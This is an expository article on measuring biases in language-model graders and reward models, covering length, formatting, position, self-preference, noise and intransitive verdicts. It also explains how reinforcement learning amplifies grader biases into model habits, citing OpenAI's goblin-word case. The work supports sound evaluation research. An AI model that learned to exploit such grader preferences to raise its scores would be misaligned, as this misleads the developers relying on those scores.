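# Finding the biases of LLM graders from data: length, style and self-preference

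## How language models grade answers, and what counts as a bias

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer almost any question in fluent prose, and its developers need a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A short script can grade a multiple-choice test but not a travel post about Hawaii, and human readers are slow and expensive. Since about 2023, developers have used other language models for much of this grading, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". A language model that scores or compares answers is a *grader*, and its output on one item is a *verdict*.

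Verdicts depend on more than an answer's quality, and can shift with its length, formatting, tone or author. A *feature* is any such property that people can describe in words and measure. Researchers can use many verdicts to work out which features influence a grader, but they first need to know how a grader reaches a verdict, and they have to decide which influences count as faults.

### From an answer to a verdict

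*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways of prompting a general-purpose chat model to grade. In pairwise comparison, the model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a mark, say from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt, and developers can also add a rubric, a written list of what should and should not count. Pairwise comparison requires many gradings when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its marks tend to change when someone swaps the grader for a newer one.

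Their pairwise prompt, shortened and reworded, runs roughly as follows:

> Act as an impartial judge. Decide which of the two answers below better answers the user's question. Weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Ignore the answers' order and length. Explain your choice briefly, then finish with A, B or C, where C means a tie.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two answers to a question about what a customer paid for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Answer A gave $115 and answer B gave $295. GPT-4 worked out the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose B. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 reached when asked the question on its own, so seeing a wrong answer apparently caused the mistake. The researchers also had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put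 its solution into the grading prompt as a reference. On ten maths questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, this reduced its failures from 14 out of 20 to 3 out of 20.

A *reward model* is a grader that gives each answer a numerical score, without needing such a prompt or writing an explanation. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, changing its output from word predictions to a single number, and training it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The score has no natural unit, so only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question is meaningful.

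### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula for turning scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, state it for reward models in the form

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities fit the human choices as well as possible. Analysts can also use the formula to estimate scores from any grader's pairwise verdicts, by finding the scores that make those verdicts most likely. The formula cannot represent a grader whose verdicts depend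 on which answer came first, or one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To learn why an answer scores well, analysts model its score as a weighted sum of its features, s = w·f, where f is the list of feature values and w is the list of their weights. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in hundreds of words | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Contains a list (1 = yes) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
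| Free of factual errors (1 = yes) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Answer A leads by 0.2, so it wins 55% of the time even though it contains an error and B does not. Without the list, A's score drops to 1.2 and its chance of winning falls to 40%. In practice, the analyst sees only the answers and verdicts, and has to choose the features and estimate their weights.

### Where the verdicts go

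Leaderboards were an early use of LLM graders. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed ratings based on 42,000 anonymous human votes next to the scores GPT-4 gave each model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, also mention benchmark construction and data curation, in which a grader's output helps determine which examples enter a training set. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the training signal. A model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

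A biased grader puts some models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, and reinforcement learning can make the bias grow. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes both problems. In a common set-up, training maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. If a feature adds δ to the score and is unrelated to anything else that earns reward, then at the optimum the odds of its appearing grow by a factor of e^(δ/β). For example, δ = 0.2 raises the chance of winning a single comparison only from 50% to 55%. With β = 0.05, however, it multiplies the odds by e^4, about 55, so a habit that began in 1% of answers ends up in about 36% of them. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these figures are only illustrative.

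OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing the creature words above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The words also spread to answers produced without the setting, and OpenAI later found many examples in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't report how large the reward advantage was, so this case doesn't show how small a preference can be and still change a model's behavior. But nobody had intended the preference, and OpenAI found the cause of the habit only after GPT-5.4 was out.

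According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models' scores have correlated with answer length, independently of content quality, since human feedback was first used on language models. The paper also reports that optimisation pressure directly causes models trained on such feedback to write longer answers.

### Bias relative to what?

A grader has a *bias* when a feature systematically affects its verdicts in a way that a stated reference standard rules out. The effect must be systematic, so a grader that decides by coin toss is unreliable but not biased. Lai and colleagues define bias as a systematic, non-random tendency that can pull a grader's assessments away from objective and equitable standards, but their definition doesn't specify whose standards. Stating the standard makes the definition more usable. Researchers mostly use human choices, known correct answers or a written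 rubric as the standard.

If human choices are the standard, a grader is unbiased when it picks a kind of answer as often as people do, which need not be 50% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with and flattered the user. People picked the sycophantic version about half the time. Three commercial chat models used as graders picked it roughly 75–85% of the time, so by this standard they are biased. But it is hard to decide which people's choices to use. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that graders and humans agreed on about 70% of pairs in a mixture of general preference datasets. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, where the human preferences came from the site's users, agreement with the one grader they tested fell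 to about 30%. Reddit users can be wrong about law, so a disagreement with them is not always the grader's error.

A grader that often agrees with humans can still be biased. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. In the remaining 15%, GPT-4 could still have favored the same kind of answer every time.

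Correct answers provide a firmer standard where they exist. Lai and colleagues use JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding with objective labels for which answer is right. They add a suspected feature to the wrong answers and count it as a bias if the grader's error rate goes up. This method doesn't work for travel posts, which have no objectively correct answer. Wedgwood and colleagues instead drop every prompt that needs an objectively correct answer, because correctness would decide most of those verdicts and hide subtler preferences.

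A written rubric can be used for any kind of question, if someone is willing to write and defend it. The pairwise prompt above already works as a rubric, since it tells the grader to ignore length and order. If either affects the grader's choice, the grader has broken the instructions, regardless of which answer a human reader would have chosen.

The same behaviour can be a bias under one of these standards and not under another. In human preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose an answer with list-style formatting over one without it 65.5% of the time. A grader that did the same would have no bias compared with human choices. Under a rubric that excludes formatting, it would choose the formatted answer 15.5 percentage points too often. If the standard is correctness, the preference is a bias when it leads the grader to pick a wrong answer over a right one, but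 the standard can't settle the question when both answers are right.

Sometimes the standard for judging bias is another language model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a reward model as biased towards an attribute if it scores answers higher on average with the attribute than without it, while a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer the version without. The paper uses Claude as a cheap substitute for human judgement, so the test will miss any bias that both graders share.

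### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

Suppose a grader responds only to how complete an answer is, and that in 70 of 100 pairs the longer answer is also the more complete one. The longer answer then wins 70 times, and an analyst who records only length and verdicts will wrongly report that the grader strongly prefers longer answers. The apparent preference disappears when the analyst compares only answers that are equally complete. This problem is called confounding, where a feature seems to affect the verdict because it is correlated with another feature that does.

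A correlation between answer length and a grader's preferences doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer often has more in it. On the MT-Bench data, *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for the human annotators as well as for the language-model grader, so by that test the humans would be biased too. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that developers who suppress length across the board can remove informative content with it.

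Confounding can also hide a bias. If weak models use more jargon than strong ones, a grader biased toward jargon will still often choose answers with less of it because they are better in other ways, and the raw correlation between jargon and the grader's choices may be near zero.

One remedy is to edit the answers so that the feature changes and the rest stays roughly the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On the edited pairs, the features' average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. Such a gap is much better evidence of bias than a correlation in unedited data, provided the edits did not change the answers' quality.

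### Starting from a list of suspects

Early studies tested for biases that researchers already had in mind. Zheng and colleagues examined position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference, which they called self-enhancement. To test for position bias, they showed graders two similar answers in both orders. Even GPT-4, the most consistent of the three graders, gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list before the original, which added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also gave their own answers higher win rates than humans did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to draw a conclusion about self-preference.

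*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the list of biases to twelve and automated the testing in a framework called CALM. The additions include fake citations, emotional tone and a note that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. For most of the twelve, a language model edits an answer or the grading instructions to introduce the suspected influence, and CALM compares the verdicts before and after. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the grader runs twice with no edit.

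The share of verdicts a grader keeps after an edit needs to be compared with the share it keeps when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. ChatGPT kept 66.2% of its verdicts after the insertion of a fake citation, against 90.6% on repetition, so the citation clearly had an effect. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% after the insertion and 85.6% on repetition, so nearly all of its apparent bias could be noise.

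CALM also treats every changed verdict as a sign of bias, on the assumption that the edits don't change quality. That assumption is doubtful for some edits. One sample edit for emotional tone adds a lament about the cruelty of reality to a statement about two decimal numbers, and a human marker might well take a point off for that.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that the familiar position, verbosity and self-preference biases still affect graders that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias now varies between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's grader may not work for another's.

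A list of biases can only be used to test for the biases on it. A grader that passes all twelve of CALM's tests may still have a worse bias that CALM doesn't cover. Methods for correcting biases have the same limit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) handles length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, but says it is unclear how well the method generalises beyond these types. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model then at the top of a leading benchmark often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between every word, a bias that someone writing a list would be unlikely to think of.

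A test can miss a bias towards a feature it checks for if it averages over the wrong questions. The same reward model showed no overall preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts, but a strong one when users asked for a how-to guide. Wedgwood and colleagues make a similar point about specialised fields such as legal advice, where nobody has drawn up a set of features to check. OpenAI's first check of verbal tics included "goblin" because a safety researcher had happened to see the word a few times and asked for it to be added.

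## Collecting verdicts and measuring the effects of order and chance

To find out what influences a grader's verdicts without deciding in advance which biases to test for, an analyst needs thousands of verdicts on answers that differ in many ways at once. The analyst chooses prompts and pairs of answers, fixes one grading prompt, shows each pair in random order, and has the grader judge some or all of the pairs again with the order swapped. An order effect is a change of verdict caused only by which answer comes first. Repeating some runs unchanged also helps, because a grader can give different verdicts on identical input. Order effects and chance can both hide a real preference, and a badly chosen order can create a false one.

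### Choosing prompts and pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues took pairs of answers from three public datasets, Community Alignment, LMArena 100k and PRISM. People had already chosen between the answers, so the researchers used those choices as a reference standard instead of collecting new ones. They kept one copy of each prompt, removed conversations that weren't in English and cut longer conversations down to the first turn. They also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, using a language model to decide whether each reply called for a subjective judgement. That left 27,734 pairs for three graders: gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview.

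Prompts where correctness settles most verdicts can hide even a strong preference about style. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of maths answers, each pair with one bulleted answer and one plain one. Correctness settles 90 pairs, and bulleted answers win half of those, or 45. If the grader picks the bulleted answer in all ten remaining pairs, it will still have picked it only 55 times out of 100. The same preference could decide far more verdicts on open-ended questions.

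The filter's instructions class definitions, calculations and technical explanations as factual, so the audit doesn't measure how style affects the grading of these. The analyst also can't tell whether a preference for bullet points ever leads the grader to pick a wrong answer over a right one. A separate set of questions with known answers would let the analyst test this.

How consistent a grader looks also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately used close pairs, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and notes that graders may be steadier when one answer is plainly better. Close pairs are useful for finding style preferences, but they probably make a grader look less consistent than it would be in ordinary use.

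### Fixing the grading prompt

The wording of the instructions affects verdicts too. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that gave the same instructions in different words and ran each 20 times on ten questions, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as graders. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-grader pairs. The sample is small, and some majorities would differ by chance on questions where a grader's verdict varies between runs of the same prompt.

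In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from chance. They gave 25 graders, none from OpenAI, 880 items under two wordings each, and issued each wording twice. One pair of wordings differed mainly in asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They then measured how much less often a grader agreed with itself across the two wordings than on identical input. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, since merging the marks into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points.

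The 4.5-point figure is the closest to a pairwise audit, but it is uncertain. Graders from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance.

Bigger changes to the prompt can have larger effects. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded how AI agents used software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered its agreement with the reference labels by 4.8–6.5 points. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. Individual verdicts could still have been unstable, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average.

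*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. An analyst should therefore use one prompt throughout and regrade a sample with a reworded prompt to see whether the main findings hold.

### How often position decides

Wedgwood and colleagues put the answers in random order, so a grader unaffected by position would choose the second answer about half the time. In fact, gpt-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, claude-sonnet-4.5 61.2% and gemini-3-flash-preview 52.1%.

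To see what 61.2% implies, take a deterministic grader, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same input. In some pairs it prefers the same answer in either order, and random order puts that answer second half the time. In a share p of pairs it picks whichever answer comes second, and in a share q it picks whichever comes first. The second answer then wins with frequency

p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 0.5 + (p − q)/2.

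Setting this equal to 0.612 gives p − q = 0.224. Since q can't be negative, position decides at least 22.4% of the pairs. The same calculation gives at least 6.2% for gpt-5.1 and 4.2% for gemini-3-flash-preview. If the grader is partly random, moving an answer from first position to second raises its chance of winning by 22.4 percentage points on average.

These figures are minimums because opposite order effects cancel. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports verdicts on pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, with each pair judged in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked whichever summary came second both times for 68 pairs, and whichever came first both times for 38. Position therefore decided 106 pairs, but the surplus is 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no cancelling, with 794 pairs favoring one position and 1 favoring the other.

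Grading every pair in both orders avoids this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this for 17 graders at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning off or minimal. Swapping the answers changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the rate ranged from 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.2%. Strong recent graders can evidently have low rates, but a new model won't necessarily have one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight graders on answers containing advertisements. Their error after a swap averaged 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%, even though they could declare ties.

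A verdict that changes after a swap could still have changed by chance. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) checked this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open-weight graders that picked the most probable word at every step. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the grader, so for these graders the changes came from order.

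Grading one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but the order of the rubric can still affect the results. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order and with a balanced mix of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased grader by the paper's measure, the top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases.

### Why a fixed order is worse than a random one

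Suppose a dataset always lists the bulleted answer second, and an analyst shows the grader each pair in that order. A grader with no bias for or against bullets, but with claude-sonnet-4.5's bias towards the second answer, would pick the bulleted one 61.2% of the time. The analyst would wrongly report a preference for bullets, and more data would make that result look more certain.

With random order, position helps the bulleted answer in half of the pairs and hurts it in the other half, so the false preference disappears. A real preference will still look weaker than it is, because bullets win only about half of the pairs decided by position. If position decides 22.4% of pairs and the grader picks bullets in 70% of the rest, the analyst will see bullets win 0.776 × 70% + 0.224 × 50%, or about 65.5% of the time.

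Researchers have run into the fixed-order problem in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of JudgeSense partly because it always put the correct answer first, so a grader that answered "A" every time looked perfect. Norman and colleagues describe a similar trap in RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. The standard loading script puts every chosen answer first. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

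kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When the right label is always "A", a grader that says "A" 90% of the time agrees with the right label on 90% of pairs. Its chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0 however good the grader is. After the order was randomised, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

The analyst should record which model wrote each answer as well as where the answer appeared. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A in 21 of 29 tasks, and calls this a first-position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, and the presentation order was random across runs. As Yagubyan acknowledges, self-preference could explain part of the result.

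### How chance weakens a finding

Suppose a grader's settled preference is for bulleted answers in a share w of pairs, and each verdict flips at random with probability e. The analyst then observes

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5).

With w = 70% and e = 10%, the observed rate is 63% + 3% = 66%. This reduces the measured preference from 20 points above an even split to 16, a factor of 1 − 2e = 0.8. Detecting the smaller effect with the same reliability takes about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many pairs.

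We can estimate e from how often repeat runs disagree, but the disagreement rate is not e itself. If each run flips with probability e = 10%, two runs disagree when exactly one of them flips, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. So if swapping the order changes 18% of this grader's verdicts, that is no evidence of an order effect.

Yagubyan graded 29 tasks 50 times each at temperature 1 and found an overall flip rate, the share of verdicts that went against the majority for their task, of 13.6%. The order of the answers varied between runs, so this figure includes the effects of both order and chance. About half of the tasks had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the rest had 23.6%. In the less stable half, a measured effect would shrink to about 0.53 times its true size. Features such as formatting may matter most when two answers are otherwise close, so the average flip rate could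 understate how much of their effect is lost.

Temperature explains much of the difference between published figures for repeat agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight graders three times each on MT-Bench with random sampling on. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and got 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563. The most consistent grader, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. At temperature 0, Norman and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. The graders differed too, so temperature can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, attributes 38–100% of the variation between repeat runs to the temperature chosen for the study.

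Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. At that setting, Yagubyan found flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests.

A grader that gives the same verdict on repeated runs can still be wrong. Of the 17 graders tested on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement, with an alpha of 0.992, but it also changed its verdict most often when the order of the answers was swapped, at 18.9%. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its marks exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's marks matched human ratings less well than Qwen's.

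### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Verdicts per pair | Order effects | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | Become noise | Stays |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | Stay | Shrinks |
| Both orders, with a tie if they disagree | 2 | Show up as ties | Shrinks somewhat |
| Majority of 11 runs in one fixed order | 11 | Stay | Shrinks a lot |

Calling a tie when the two orders give different verdicts seems to throw away little information. On JudgeBench, Shaik and colleagues found that the original verdict was right in 60–69% of pairs where swapping the order left it unchanged, but in only 47–51% of pairs where it flipped, which is no better than guessing. The analyst can estimate preferences from the stable pairs alone, but that estimate doesn't describe all pairs.

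Majority votes require more runs. Yagubyan estimates that it takes 3 runs for a majority to match the 50-run verdict 90% of the time, and 11 runs for 95%. On the unstable tasks, 15 runs are needed for 90%, and 50 aren't enough for 95%. Voting does improve accuracy somewhat. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's graders checked whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, a majority of three runs scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than a single run, while turning sampling off scored slightly lower than a single run. But voting can't remove a bias that every run shares. As *LLM Judges as Raters* points out, repeating the runs only makes the biased estimate more precise.

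If unused pairs are plentiful and the number of verdicts is fixed, it is usually better to grade each pair once, in a random order, than to grade half as many pairs in both orders. When the preference is weak, the grader is deterministic and position decides its verdict on 22.4% of pairs, grading both orders gives an estimate with about 1.55 times the variance of grading each pair once. Grading both orders is better only when position decides more than half of the pairs, or when new pairs are hard to get. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* likewise concludes that random shuffling is enough if the only aim is a better correlation with human ratings.

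The analyst still needs to grade some pairs in both orders to measure the order effect. A reasonable plan for 27,734 pairs is to grade them all once in random order, then take 1,000 at random and grade them three more times, once with the order swapped, once unchanged and once with a reworded prompt. This adds about 11% more gradings and, if the flip rate is 20%, would measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points.

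## Checking whether the verdicts fit a single scale of quality

The Bradley–Terry model and weighted sums of features both assume that each answer has one score and that the verdict on a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. Fitting produces weights even if this assumption is false, so the assumption is worth testing first. The test needs verdicts on three answers to the same question.

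### Why no scale can fit a cycle

A grader is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle. Whatever scores the answers have, the three differences add up to zero:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

If a grader prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts form a cycle. For a single scale to match all three verdicts, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would all have to be positive. But these differences add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a single scale can match at most two of the verdicts. Reward models never produce cycles, because they score each answer separately, but a prompted grader that compares answers can.

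The proof also covers a weighted sum of features, as long as each answer has its own feature values, because the sum is then a score for that answer. Some methods compute features from the pair instead. Wedgwood and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using about four of its 32 features. For three answers, the embedding differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, but the sparse features may not, because the network drops weak ones. Suppose A is warmer in tone than B by 0.3, B is warmer than C by 0.3, and the network drops anything below 0.5. The warmth feature is then 0 for A against B, 0 for B against C and 0.6 for A against C. A model with such features satisfies the single-scale assumption only approximately,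 so a good fit doesn't prove that the grader has a single scale.

### Counting cycles

An analyst can't run the test on the 27,734 pairs from the previous section, because they include only one pair per prompt. The analyst could instead pick 500 prompts at random, add a third answer to each, and grade all three pairs in both orders, which takes 3,000 verdicts. If 2% of triples are cycles, this sample will give the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

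A grader that has to pick a winner can give eight combinations of verdicts on a triple, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A grader that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples, as would one that always picked the first answer, if the order were random for each comparison.

Scoring well below 25% is easy, though. Suppose a grader has a fixed ranking of the three answers, but each verdict flips at random with probability e. A cycle appears if only the verdict on the best and worst answers flips, or if only the other two verdicts flip. The probability is

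e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A flip rate of 5% produces cycles in 4.75% of triples, and Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6% would produce them in 11.8%. An observed cycle rate near e(1 − e), where e is the flip rate, gives no reason to doubt that the grader has a single scale.

To separate the causes, the analyst can count cycles twice, first with one random order per pair and then only among triples where all three verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped. For each cycle that remains, the analyst can run each pair again, say ten times in each order, with random sampling on. If the grader uses a single scale, at least one of the three pairs has a true win rate of 50% or less in the direction of the cycle. The chance that this pair's verdict goes in that direction in 15 or more of the 20 new runs is about 2% at most, so a cycle in which all three pairs reach 15 is probably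 real.

### How often graders produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks models by how often a grader prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. The graders were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order, averaged the probability that the grader gave to each answer, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

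GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 3.98% of instructions when the three models differed widely in strength, and on 8.45% when all three were close. These figures include both cycles and ties that don't fit a ranking. Without the tie band, they fall to 0.25% and 2.86%. Only these lower figures can be compared with the 25% benchmark. With ties allowed, 14 of the 27 possible combinations of verdicts don't fit a ranking, so a grader choosing evenly at random between win, loss and tie would be intransitive 52% of the time.

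Nearly all of the violations involved order effects. For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winners in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of those was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Part of this difference may arise because verdicts also hold steady when the answers differ more in quality. Reducing order effects doesn't guarantee transitivity. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing, the number of instructions with the same winners in both orders rose from 217 to 301, but the total number of intransitive instructions also rose, from 68 to 153.

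GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21–23% of instructions with the tie band and on at most 2% without it. The researchers suspect that after they averaged out the order effect, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined its verdicts. A grader that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is no evidence that a grader is unbiased.

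*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When judging coherence, four graders produced cycles in an average of 0.8–4.1% of triples, and 33–50% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar warn that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency. But even a low rate per triple can give many documents a cycle, because eight summaries make 56 triples. Llama-3.1-70B produced cycles in 0.8% of triples and at least one cycle in 33% of documents. If cycles occurred independently at that rate, about 36% of documents would have at least one.

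The warning applies better to Mistral Small. Only half of the documents had a cycle, whereas its 4.1% rate would put one in about 90% of them if cycles fell at random across triples. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Some clustering is normal, because one flipped verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles. Order effects may also have contributed, since there were too few calls to grade every pair equally often in both orders.

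Violation rates can be higher on long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It classes a triple as untestable if the first two verdicts don't form a chain, for example when B beats both A and C. If the reported rates leave those triples out, coin flips would produce a violation rate of 50%, not 25%.

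### Ties that do not add up

The main dispute is over how much these violations matter. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six newer graders on 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays. They had the graders compare each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every grader on both sets. In almost all the violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

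| Grader and texts | Strict cycles | All violations, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, three close models (Xu and colleagues) | 2.86% | 8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three close models (Xu and colleagues) | 1.99% | 20.87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reading passages (Brocai and Becker) | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, reading passages (Brocai and Becker) | 0.0% | 27.2% |

Verdicts can fit a single scale of quality even if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. For example, if the scores are 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the grader only detects gaps larger than 1, the first two pairs will tie but A will beat C. A single scale can't explain a tie between A and C when A beats B and B beats C, because A's lead over C is the sum of two leads that were each large enough to detect. This second pattern made up between 0% and 4.9% of triples. Studies that count both patterns as violations therefore overstate how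 often the single-scale assumption fails.

Brocai and Becker also argue that intransitivity is a poor guide to which grader ranks texts best. Across their 12 combinations of grader and text set, intransitivity correlated at −0.61 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant after correction. Consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart correlated at +0.90. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate link, and neither text set contains chatbot answers. Their argument also concerns rankings, where mistakes on close pairs have little effect, but those pairs matter more in a search for style biases.

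### Evidence that noise is not the whole story

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a single scale with independent noise requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented the items in both orders and gave them random labels.

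On every task, every model made choices that a single scale with noise could not explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

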